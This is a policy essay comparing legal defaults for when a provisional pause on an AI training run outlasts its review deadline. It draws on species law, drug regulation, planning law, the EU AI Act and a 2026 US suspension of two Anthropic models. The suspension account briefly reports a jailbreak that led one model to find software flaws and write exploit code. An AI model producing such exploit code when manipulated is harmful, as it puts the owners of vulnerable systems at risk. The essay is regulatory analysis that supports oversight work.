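The Sacramento River salmon stayed protected because the National Marine Fisheries Service used its emergency power twice. Its *Endangered and Threatened Species; Status of Sacramento River Winter-run Chinook Salmon* (1994) reports that the agency published its proposal for a permanent listing on 20 March 1990, less than two weeks before the first emergency listing expired. The agency then issued a second emergency listing "to avoid a hiatus in protection". The FRONTIER Act would forbid this kind of repeat unless the facts had materially changed. A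 similar ban in species law could have left the salmon unprotected for about seven months. Without such a ban, an agency can extend a 240-day limit to 480 days by starting the permanent listing process late.

The Snake River salmon are a counterexample to the rabbit case. They were already protected as threatened when the National Marine Fisheries Service used an emergency rule in 1994 to classify them temporarily as endangered, a more serious category. Congress then imposed a moratorium on listings, which kept the agency from making the change permanent. The agency's *Endangered and Threatened Species; Withdrawal of Proposed Rule* (1998) explains that it dropped the permanent change because the risk had fallen. The number of adult spring and summer salmon returning to one dam fell from 3,915 in 1994 to 1,799 in 1995, but reached 45,082 in 1997.

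The lapse did no obvious lasting harm in that case, but nobody could have known this in April 1995, and the numbers got worse before they improved. The fish also still had a lower level of protection. A paused AI run might have no comparable safeguard after its pause lapsed, unless the law required extra monitoring or tighter security.

A seven-month gap like the rabbit's would probably matter more for AI, because the developer in the example might finish its model and release it in that time. If it published the model's weights, a later order could not recall every copy.

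### Silence as approval

Deemed approval usually applies to a different situation, in which someone asks for permission and the authority doesn't answer. France adopted it as a general principle in a law of 12 November 2013. Until then, two months of silence from a French authority had normally meant refusal, but the law made it mean acceptance.

The exceptions are extensive. The law left out requests for money, most complaints and appeals, and dealings between public bodies and their staff. It also let the government exclude other procedures by decree where automatic acceptance would conflict with international commitments, national security, constitutional principles or public order. The government could also make exceptions for the sake of good administration.

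Article 13(4) of the EU Services Directive of 2006 applies the same principle to businesses that need permission to provide a service. If the authority doesn't respond within its published time limit, the business can treat permission as granted. The authority can extend the limit once, for a limited time, if the case is complex. Member states can make different arrangements to protect the legitimate interests of third parties or for "overriding reasons relating to the public interest", which include public safety, public health and environmental protection.

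EU law rules out silent approval in some hazardous fields. In *Commission v Belgium* (2001), the EU's Court of Justice held that Belgium could not use it under five environmental directives covering matters such as waste and groundwater. The directives required authorities to examine each application individually, and an authority that stays silent may not have done so.

Lawmakers who favored treating a regulator's silence as consent made exceptions where a wrong approval could hurt people other than the applicant. A paused training run would easily fit such an exception, because the regulator has a specific warning and the people at risk have no part in the case. Before 2016, American chemicals law was more permissive and let a company start making a new chemical if regulators did not act in time.

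These exceptions are evidence against a lapse rule for AI, but they aren't conclusive. The French ones protect public money and administrative convenience as well as safety, and the Services Directive permits exceptions without requiring them. The exceptions also mostly concern people who want to start something new, whereas a paused developer has already lost the use of its chips. American law lets restraining orders and emergency listings expire, despite the risk of irreparable harm, because officials impose them before anyone has fully tested the evidence.

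A provisional AI pause involves both a possible hazard and an untested restriction. A lapse rule suits it best when the deadline is realistic, the case gets priority, and the reviewing body can grant a short extension. Without these conditions, the comparison with hazardous permits is more persuasive, and the run should not restart just because the reviewing body has missed the deadline.

### What counts as a decision made in time?

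Suppose the panel's abstaining member changes her mind at 6 p.m. on day 60, giving the regulator its fifth vote. The chair signs the decision the next morning, and the developer hears about it on day 64. Whether the pause has lapsed depends on which of these events had to happen by the deadline.

The D.C. Circuit considered a similar question in *Gundersen Lutheran Medical Center, Inc. v. Kathleen Sebelius* (FindLaw). Gundersen, a hospital, had asked Medicare for a higher payment rate for dialysis. By law, the request would count as approved unless the government disapproved it within 60 working days, which ended on 25 September 2001. On 21 September the government sent a written refusal to the insurance company that handled such requests for it, but the company did not tell the hospital until 1 October.

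The court ruled in 2011 that the refusal was in time. The law required the government to disapprove the request by the deadline, but did not require it to notify the hospital by then. But the court held that a decision an official had made privately, or had only discussed with other officials, would not be enough. Because silence meant approval, the government had to prove that it had refused in time, and it did so with a written refusal sent before the deadline.

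On the same reasoning, the panel's late fifth vote would probably fail, because nobody had put the decision in writing by the end of day 60. If the chair had signed it that evening and sent it to the regulator, the pause would continue even if the developer hadn't been told. The developer might then restart training on day 61 and unknowingly break the law. Gundersen could have telephoned to ask whether the government had decided, and a law on AI pauses could require a developer to check in the same way before restarting. It would be safer to require the panel to notify the developer by the deadline, or to post every decision immediately in a register the developer can consult.

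The law should also define the deadline. Gundersen's 60 working days took 85 calendar days, so a 60-day limit could give an AI panel just over twelve weeks if the law counted working days, or less than nine if it counted calendar days. The Virginia case depended on whether a court order ended at the close of business or at midnight, and the fifth vote at six in the evening would raise the same question. A tied vote needs its own rule, since the panel has acted in time but has not confirmed the restriction.

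### Should the public receive a warning?

If a dangerous run can restart because no one made a decision by the deadline, the people it might affect have an interest in knowing that the deadline is near. California dealt with this problem in its Permit Streamlining Act of 1977, under which a building project can count as approved if the local authority takes too long to decide. Ellinwood, in *Mahon v. County of San Mateo*, explains how the rule changed. The city of Ojai missed a deadline and then argued that automatic approval would be unfair to neighbors who had received no notice. A court rejected this argument in 1986 because the city had been responsible for giving notice.

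The legislature responded in 1987 by requiring public notice before automatic approval. If the authority failed to give notice, the applicant could do so instead. The applicant's notice had to explain that the project would count as approved unless the authority acted within 60 days.

Mahon applied in early 1999 to build two houses in San Mateo County. County staff approved the plans, withdrew their approval because they had not told the neighbors, and then approved the plans again almost a year later. The neighbors appealed, and in August 2001 the county's governing board sent the case back to its planning commission, where it stayed for more than two years. Mahon argued that the county's silence had amounted to approval. The court ruled against him in 2006 because the notice sent to neighbors had described the houses but had not warned that the county's silence could count as approval.

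The neighbors already knew about the project and had objected to it, so the missing sentence may have made little practical difference, but Mahon still lost the benefit of the deadline because of it. If a law on AI pauses made public notice a condition of the lapse, a regulator could keep a training run stopped indefinitely by failing to publish the notice. California addresses this problem by letting the applicant give the notice, which would work here too. For example, either side could announce on day 40 that training would resume on day 61 unless the panel confirmed the pause.

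Such a notice would let outside testers send evidence to the panel and let companies that run vulnerable systems prepare. It could leave out technical details that might help an attacker. The FRONTIER Act does not require such a notice for its provisional orders.

Ellinwood also found that California authorities could avoid the deadline altogether, as the law stood in 2006. The time limit did not start running until the authority had completed its environmental review of the project. That review had its own time limits but no penalty for missing them, so the authority could delay the start for as long as it liked. An AI law would have the same weakness if the 60 days began only when the regulator declared its file complete. Counting from the moment the developer receives the order, as the FRONTIER Act does for its 45 days, would prevent this.

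## What happens when a restriction stays until someone lifts it?

Under a persistence rule, the paused run in the example stays off after day 60 until the panel votes to lift the pause. MIRI's draft treaty has this rule for halted runs, and American regulators apply it to drug trials they have stopped. The US government also used it, without a deadline, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. The rule prevents a dangerous run from restarting before the reviewers finish their review, but it can also delay a harmless run for just as long.

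### The argument for keeping the pause

A missed deadline is not evidence that a model is safe. If the unfinished model could break into computer systems on day 0, it can still do so on day 61, whether the panel missed the deadline because it was split, short of staff or busy with another case. The threats to the pygmy rabbit likewise continued after its emergency listing expired.

This argument assumes the warning was sound. If the day-0 test was misleading, the model was harmless all along, and the panel's delay doesn't change that. At the deadline, nobody knows whether the test was misleading. The case for persistence therefore depends on a wrong restart doing much more harm than a longer wait.

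Another argument for keeping the restriction until someone lifts it is that this gives the developer a reason to supply evidence. The developer has the test logs, the saved copies of the model, the engineers who built it and the chips needed to run more tests. A regulator can demand some of this, but the developer largely controls how quickly and fully it answers. If the pause will lapse on day 60, the developer gains little by helping the panel reach a decision that might go against it. If the pause will continue, the developer loses money and perhaps its lead over rivals with each day of delay, so it has good reason to hand over the logs, invite outside testers and fix whatever caused the alarm.

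The incentive works only if the developer can produce evidence that would satisfy the reviewers. A developer can show that it has closed a particular security hole, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Testers can only report that they looked for the ability and didn't find it, so a cautious panel could always ask for another test.

### Stops with no finding and no way out

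The main objection to this default is that nobody has to show that the danger is real. A regulator can stop a training run on weak evidence, and the stop then continues until someone acts. Officials who want the run to stay stopped have no reason to finish the review, and those with other work have little reason to hurry. A two-month delay sets the developer back, but after a year the unfinished model may be obsolete. The pause will then have had the same effect as a halt confirmed by review, without the finding that should support one.

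The developer may also not know what would end the pause. In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn makes this criticism of Anthropic's June 2026 call for a worldwide pause in advanced AI development. He asks what safety researchers would have to achieve before development could resume, and who would verify it. Without exit criteria, he argues, a pause is "merely a deferral". The same problem arises when a pause covers a single training run. A developer that knows only that officials consider its model too dangerous cannot tell whether to retrain it, tighten security or give up.

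Supporters of persistence can reply that good exit criteria are hard to write on day 0, when the regulator has little more than one odd test result. Strict criteria might deal with the wrong danger, and reviewers will know more after further tests. This is a reason to let the criteria change but not to omit them, since even on day 0 the regulator can state which result prompted the order and what kind of evidence would address the concern.

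The law can also limit the risk of an indefinite pause without letting the run restart by default. It can require written reasons, give the regulator a fixed time to answer a request to lift the pause, and let the developer take an unanswered request to someone else. Each of these protections exists in American drug regulation or in the planning laws of England or New South Wales. Anthropic had much less protection in June 2026.

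### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who used it to defend computer systems. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

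Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying it.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

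Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the other allows license requirements where the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence is unacceptable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain what intelligence work the models would make possible.

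The alarm seems to have come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, or a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, disputed that the jailbreak was serious. The company said it had seen the technique uncover only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic still complied with the directive, and repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process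 set out in law.

The government's supporters described the dispute differently. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). No independent body decided between the two accounts.

### An order "until further notice"

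The letter set no end date. Lutnick wrote that the license requirement would apply "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the requirement would last until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, sent another letter to revise or withdraw it. It mentions no date by which BIS had to review the order.

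Lutnick explained how Anthropic could apply for a license, but apparently not what it would have to do to end the license requirement. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives wrote to ask him what criteria he would use to withdraw the order or restore public access, how long that would take, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

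Jay Obernolte, one of the four, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later. The bill's provisions for written findings, a hearing and a 45-day limit would settle several of these questions for any future order.

The suspension was therefore an extreme persistence rule, with no deadline and no reviewing body apart from the department that had issued the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS does not need their approval to send a letter imposing a license requirement. Kessler said that the government had made its own assessment of the risk, and indicated that this was the job of CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department.

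The department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place and that Lutnick could change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

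### What ended the suspension

The episode supports the argument that a developer will produce evidence if its model stays off until it does. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. They ran Amazon's technique on older and less capable models and found that all of them could produce the same exploit code. They also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks risky ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stopped the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. However, the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

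A paused training run might not get attention as quickly as this order did. Anthropic had lost its newest commercial products and was preparing to sell shares to the public. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter asking the government to lift the order. Rozenshtein noted that officials also wanted a quick end, since a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. An unfinished model, by contrast, has no customers to complain, and if the government kept the pause confidential, outside experts might not know there was anything to protest.

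The terms of the withdrawal also show how an open-ended stop puts officials in a strong position to ask for more than the removal of the original danger. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. An agreement about future models goes well beyond fixing one jailbreak. But Anthropic described its wider cooperation as partly a continuation of earlier work, so it is hard to know how much the suspension added.

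*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the department also kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lawyers at Spencer Fane object that the withdrawal letter contains no criteria for reimposing them and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

No court ruled on the order. Anthropic chose to cooperate instead of suing, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked a judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

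The order may have exceeded the department's powers. Mayer Brown's lawyers cite three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely through the cloud does not count as an export, and Anthropic's users received only the model's answers, not a copy of the model. But no court tested the order during the 18 days it lasted. A developer that hopes to regain access within weeks by negotiating has little reason to begin a lawsuit that could take months.

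The order stopped access to finished models but not training, so Anthropic could continue to develop new ones. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues more generally that restrictions imposed just before release do not slow the most advanced development. The suspension is useful evidence about how an open-ended order works, but it doesn't show what happens to a half-finished training run when the chips go idle.

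Rozenshtein warned that the order might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A law on training pauses could create a similar obstacle if it barred all use of the unfinished model, because the developer would need new test results to end the pause but couldn't run the tests. As a safeguard, the law should let named staff and outside testers work on a saved copy in a secure environment.

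### Drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses opposite defaults at different points in a drug trial. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA an application. Unless the agency objects, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, even if nobody there has finished reading it.

The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one already under way. In a suspended trial, the company cannot recruit new patients, and it should take existing patients off the drug unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them. The FDA can impose a hold if the trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or if the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk.

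Once a hold is in place, the company can no longer proceed just because the FDA hasn't responded. Under the regulation on clinical holds, 21 CFR 312.42 in the eCFR, the company can ask the FDA to lift the hold and send a complete response, which addresses every problem the FDA identified. The FDA then has 30 calendar days to lift or maintain the hold and give its reasons in writing. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998) added this deadline to the regulation. Even if the 30 days have passed, the company may not resume the trial until the FDA tells it to.

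If the same rules applied to the paused training run, the case might go like this:

- Day 0: the regulator orders the run to stop, perhaps by telephone, and briefly explains why.
- Day 30: the regulator's time to send a full written explanation runs out.
- Day 45: the developer asks to restart, and sends new test results and an answer to every point.
- Day 75: the regulator's time to reply runs out.
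- Day 76: the run stays off if the regulator has not replied.

The developer has some protection here that Anthropic lacked. It knows the regulator's concerns, and once it answers them, the regulator must reply with reasons within 30 days. If the reply is late, the developer can point to a clear breach of duty, although it may still have to go to court to get an answer.

One weakness of the clock is that it starts only when the company's response is complete. FDA's *SOPP 8201*, a procedure for staff who review biological products, separates complete responses from partial ones, in which the company promises more data later. It also lets staff continue a hold if a complete response reveals a new problem. That is sensible if the problem is real, but a company could answer every question and then get new ones, waiting another 30 days after each reply. An AI developer would face a greater risk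 of this than a drug company, because experts agree less about which tests would show that a model is safe.

The FDA's two defaults reflect the difference between a waiting period and a pause. The 30-day rule prevents the agency from blocking research by doing nothing, while the agency imposes a hold because of a specific problem that will still exist if it replies late.

The agency connected these rules when it wrote them in 1987. One commenter wanted companies to get at least 48 hours' notice of a hold, and another proposed that a hold unrelated to patients' safety or rights should not take effect until the company had used all its appeals. FDA rejected both ideas in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. Its reviewers needed a quick and informal way to stop a trial because they had little time: a trial could begin after 30 days, and the company could later change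 it without warning. Letting trials start by default is easier if officials can stop them quickly and keep them stopped.

An AI law could combine the defaults in the same way. Routine training runs would start after a fixed period unless the regulator objected, and a run stopped because of a specific warning would need permission to resume. Legislators can also require permission from the beginning, as Congress did for new chemicals in 2016.

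The regulations set no maximum length for a hold. If every trial under an application has been on hold for a year, the FDA may make the application inactive after giving the company notice and 30 days to object. It may propose to end an application that has been inactive for five years. In 1987 the agency thought that a year "should generally be more than sufficient time" to raise the problems behind a hold and try to resolve them. That was only an expectation, so it is weak evidence of how long holds actually last. A year would also be a long wait for an AI developer, whose rivals might release several new models in that time.

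### Letting someone else decide

Planning law offers another remedy for an authority that doesn't answer. In New South Wales, if a local council has not decided an application to build in time, the law treats the application as refused. *Deemed Refusal After 40 Business Days* (Min, 2026) gives the usual period as 40 days, with 60 or 90 days for some larger or more complex projects.

Deemed refusal is meant to help the applicant, though it sounds worse than an open-ended wait. The applicant still cannot build, but can now appeal to the state's Land and Environment Court without waiting for a formal decision. The court takes the council's place and decides afresh whether the project should go ahead, without considering whether the council was at fault for being late. Before a full hearing, the two sides must try to settle the case with the help of a court commissioner.

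Similarly, a local planning authority in England normally has eight weeks to decide an application, or thirteen for a major development. If it misses the deadline, the applicant can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, a national body, which can decide the application itself.

A paused developer would gain less from suing over the delay than from appealing a deemed refusal. If the developer won the lawsuit, the court would order the same divided or overworked panel to decide, whereas an appeal moves the whole question to a new decision-maker.

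If the panel has not decided by day 60, the law could treat its silence as a refusal to lift the pause on a training run, which the developer could then appeal. The appeal body would consider all the evidence available by then, including tests the developer had run since day 0. It could uphold the pause, lift it, or let training resume under conditions such as tighter security. The developer could also wait for the panel instead of appealing if it expected a favorable decision soon.

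The appeal body would need people who can judge technical evidence, clearance to see classified material, and enough computing power to repeat an important test. An ordinary court would have to get most of this from outside. If it relied on the regulator's own experts, the developer would still not get an independent view of the evidence. The appeal body should therefore have its own advisers or use testers whom both sides accept.

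If a pause had no expiry date and the law limited early court challenges, as the FRONTIER Act does, the developer could be left without any independent review for as long as the panel went without making a decision.

An appeal also won't help much if the appeal body is as slow as the panel, and a panel that missed all its deadlines would pass on its entire backlog. The appeal body would need its own deadline, and legislators would have to choose what happens if that deadline passes without a decision. They could keep the pause in force because the danger is still unexamined, or let it lapse because the government has had two chances to justify it and the developer has waited months for an answer.

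## What happens when silence makes a provisional measure final?

Under an escalation rule, the paused run in the example stays off after day 60 and the panel's review ends. The EU AI Act has a rule of this kind for AI systems on the market. Two American laws from other fields set a harsh automatic outcome to pressure an agency or Congress to act on time. The agency met its final deadline, but Congress did not.

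### Silence as agreement and silence as a threat

A legislature may let silence confirm a measure because it expects most measures to be uncontroversial. If a regulator sends its order and reasons to everyone who might disagree, and none of them objects within three months, a full review would probably waste time. The silence is some evidence that the order was sound, but only if the recipients had the time and expertise to check it.

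A legislature may also try to force a decision by choosing a default outcome that the reviewing body badly wants to avoid. If the deadline passes anyway, the threat has failed, and the default takes effect without anyone having determined whether the model is dangerous.

The rules should depend on why the legislature lets silence make a provisional measure final. If it treats silence as agreement, it should require wide notice and let a single objection start a proper review. If it uses the default as a threat to make the reviewing body decide, wide notice does little. The threat works only if that body dislikes the default, has enough staff to decide in time, and cannot postpone the deadline.

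Either way, a developer can end up with a lasting penalty without any finding to support it. In the example, four members voted to confirm the pause, one vote short of the number needed, and an escalation rule gives them the result they wanted anyway. The escalation rule makes the public no safer on day 61 than a persistence rule would, because the chips would be idle under both.

Escalation adds finality. Once the result is settled, the developer can use its chips for other work and appeal, and other regulators can act on the result. But New South Wales gives applicants much the same benefit through deemed refusal, which lets them appeal at once. The lack of a finding matters less if the appeal body examines all the evidence afresh, as the New South Wales court does. If it checks only whether the panel followed its procedure, nobody may ever decide whether the danger was real.

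An escalation rule could also make regulators slower to order a pause. In the desert tortoise case, the D.C. Circuit accepted weaker evidence for an emergency listing partly because the normal procedure had to follow. A regulator whose order might become lasting by default would have reason to wait for better evidence. A developer's opponents could exploit the rule too, since they would only have to prevent a decision.

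### How Article 79 works

Each EU country must name a market surveillance authority, which checks products on its national market. The procedure for a risky AI system, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* reproduces in full, runs as follows:

1. The authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
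2. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company does too little, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system on its national market.
4. The authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states. It must describe the alleged breach, the risk, the company's arguments, and how long the measure will last.
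5. If neither the Commission nor any other country's authority objects within three months of receiving the notification, the law treats the measure as justified. The period is 30 days if the breach concerns a practice that the Act prohibits outright, such as harmful manipulation.

The other authorities must also take suitable measures without undue delay, such as withdrawing the system from their own markets. One country's ban can therefore spread across the EU without anyone reviewing it.

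Article 79 partly addresses the worry about penalties without findings, because before the three months begin, a national authority has examined the system and found a breach, and the company has had a chance to fix it. Silence then extends the effect of that finding. In the paused training run, the regulator has only one worrying test result, so the panel's silence would have to take the place of a finding.

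Only the Commission or another authority can start a review by objecting. The company cannot, but it keeps its procedural rights under the EU's general law on market surveillance.

### What follows an objection

A single objection prevents automatic confirmation. According to the European Commission's *Article 81* page, the Commission then consults the company and the authority that took the measure, and decides whether it is justified. The Commission can also open this review itself if it considers the measure contrary to EU law. If the Commission upholds the measure, every member state must restrict the system. If not, the country that imposed the measure must withdraw it.

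The Commission has six months to decide, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. If the other authorities received a notification on 1 March, the dates would be:

| Event | Ordinary breach | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic confirmation if nobody has objected | 1 June | 31 March |
| Commission's decision due if somebody has | 1 September | 30 April |

The Commission's deadline also runs from the notification, so an objection on the last possible day would leave it about three months to decide on an ordinary breach and 30 days on a prohibited practice.

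Article 81 does not specify what happens if the Commission misses its own deadline. The national measure would probably stay in force, because the country must withdraw it only if the Commission finds it unjustified. Other countries would not yet have a Commission decision to follow. In practice, an objection would replace the escalation rule with a persistence rule in one country. The national measure would hurt the company less than an EU-wide ban, but it could last as long as the Commission's delay.

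### The 2026 amendments and use so far

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, left Articles 79 and 81 unchanged but removed many important systems from the national authorities' control. The amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The Commission's AI Office now has sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would normally include a leading developer's chatbot. Before restricting such a system, the AI Office must notify the authority for the market concerned, but it can act even if that authority objects. The silence rule in Article 79 refers to measures by a member state's authority, so it probably doesn't apply to the AI Office.

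A national authority that suspects one of these systems of a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office then has four months to announce whether it will act. The amendments set no default if it fails to answer.

They also delayed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, Article 79 cases will mostly concern prohibited practices or the duty to disclose AI-generated content. Article 79 measures restrict only the sale and use of a system, so they could not stop the training run in the example.

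No national authority appears to have announced an Article 79 measure by early December 2026. An early opportunity for one is the ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the biggest sites were still online that day. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

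The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that the Commission began by asking Google, Apple and Meta for information under a different law. If a national authority banned a nudification site under Article 79, other authorities would have 30 days to object, and few would want to defend the site. Letting silence confirm a ban suits a case like this, where the breach is clear and a full review would add little.

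### Is anyone there to object?

Silence is poor evidence of agreement if nobody is reading the notifications. EU governments had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 countries on the Commission's list of national contact points. In June, artificialintelligenceact.eu counted nine countries that had named both kinds of authority the Act requires, twelve that had made a start, and six that had named none. Austria still had no competent authority on 2 December, according to a press release from its Green party, Grüne (2026).

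Even a well-staffed authority might leave the checking to others. Each authority has some reason to check, because it may have to enforce the result in its own market. But if 26 other countries and the Commission receive the same notification, each can assume that somebody else will find any mistake.

Elsewhere in the Act, silence is better evidence of agreement. The Commission can write certain detailed rules, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either institution can extend this period by another three months, which helps if one needs more time. Because only these two can object, each has less reason to rely on the other to do so.

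Article 79 provides no extension, so an unsure authority has to object if it wants more time. A law on AI pauses could instead treat a reviewer's silence as agreement only if the reviewer had confirmed receiving the evidence. If too few reviewers had confirmed this by the deadline, the pause would remain provisional.

### The hazardous waste deadlines

A 1976 law gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write rules on hazardous waste, and the agency missed the deadline. Congress responded in 1984 with amendments that used a ban as a threat. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* explains that these amendments often took effect whether or not the agency had issued regulations.

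The amendments required EPA to set standards for treating hazardous waste before companies disposed of it on land, for example by burying it. The earliest deadlines were for wastes that were especially hazardous or widespread, and the last was 8 May 1990. If EPA had set no standard for a waste by then, the law would ban its disposal on land, with a narrow exception for sites where companies could show that the waste would not escape.

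On 8 May 1990, the day of the deadline, the EPA announced the last of its five scheduled rules, which together covered hundreds of wastes (EPA, 1990). It published the standards on 1 June, so it might have been late if the law had required publication by the deadline.

The same agency had missed an ordinary deadline in the same field, which suggests that the threat helped. But the comparison is rough, because the government had given the earlier program little money and the new timetable allowed five and a half years instead of 18 months.

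EPA had good reason to avoid the ban. Companies with nowhere to put their waste would have blamed the agency, and they needed the standards to keep using land disposal. EPA could also write the rules itself and had no power to move the deadline.

The ban would also have rested on a judgment about the whole practice, because Congress had already decided that companies should not put untreated hazardous waste in the ground. If an escalation rule halted one AI model after one inconclusive test, neither the legislature nor the panel would have made a comparable judgment about that model.

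### The automatic budget cuts of 2013

The Budget Control Act of 2011 relied on a similar threat, which failed. The Act created a congressional committee, split evenly between Republicans and Democrats, to propose ways to reduce the deficit. If Congress did not pass at least $1.2 trillion in reductions over ten years by 15 January 2012, automatic spending cuts, called sequestration, would begin on 2 January 2013.

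Few officials presented the cuts as good policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration as a Budget Enforcement* (2013) explains that lawmakers have generally used such cuts to press Congress into meeting its own budget goals. Werfel (2012), in testimony for the White House budget office, called the cuts a "blunt instrument" that should not take effect. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, said in a remark published by Time that the sequester "was designed to be irrational."

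The committee could not agree on a plan. According to the Baker Institute's *Reflecting on the Budget Control Act of 2011 and Its Relevance Now*, Congress then postponed the cuts to 1 March 2013, when they took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Good Riddance, Lawmakers Say in Last Deal to Avoid Sequestration* describes lawmakers as stuck with spending levels many had never intended.

The threat failed because each side could dislike the cuts and still prefer them to the other side's offer. The Economic Policy Institute's *Sequestration was never about fiscal responsibility* argues that Republicans accepted the cuts because they opposed any replacement that raised revenue. The institute leans left, but *Is the 'Budget Sequester' Back?*, from the free-market Institute for Policy Innovation, offers some evidence that not everyone on the right disliked the cuts. It praises them for reducing federal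 spending and expresses hope for more. President Obama insisted that any replacement include new revenue.

Congress could also weaken its own threat by changing the law, as it did when it postponed the cuts for two months, but EPA could not have changed its deadline this way.

### Would the members of an AI panel dislike the default?

The threat of a default works if the people who can make the decision would rather make it than accept the default. On a divided panel, this has to be true of enough members to form a majority, however unpopular the default is overall.

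In the example, the four members who voted to confirm the pause would get a confirmed halt by waiting. The states that wanted UN sanctions on Iran to return in 2025 were in a similar position. The four members who voted to lift the pause would dislike the default, but they are one vote short and would need the member who abstained to join them.

When silence makes a provisional pause final, the threat of a final halt can push an undecided reviewer only toward lifting the pause, because voting to confirm it has the same result as doing nothing. A legislature might choose this escalation rule out of caution and end up pressing her to let the run restart. The threat would also do nothing to make the evidence clearer.

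EPA's choice was different because it could prevent the ban by setting conditions for safe disposal. An AI panel would have a similar option if it could let training resume under tighter security or closer monitoring. Reviewers who disliked both an unexplained halt and an unconditional restart might then agree on conditions before the deadline.

Many reviewers might not mind a halt. The public would blame them if they let a dangerous model continue and it caused a disaster, but if they stopped a harmless one, few people outside the company would notice what they had lost. Unlike Fable 5, an unfinished model also has no users to press for a quick end to the halt.

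The developer would strongly dislike a confirmed halt, but it has no vote. It could supply evidence and offer to accept conditions, as it could under a persistence rule. The added threat of confirmation might make it do so sooner, but the panel could still leave its submissions unread.

The threat of a harsher default also would not give an evaluation unit more people or computers if several models needed urgent tests at once. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission gained new powers over advanced models.

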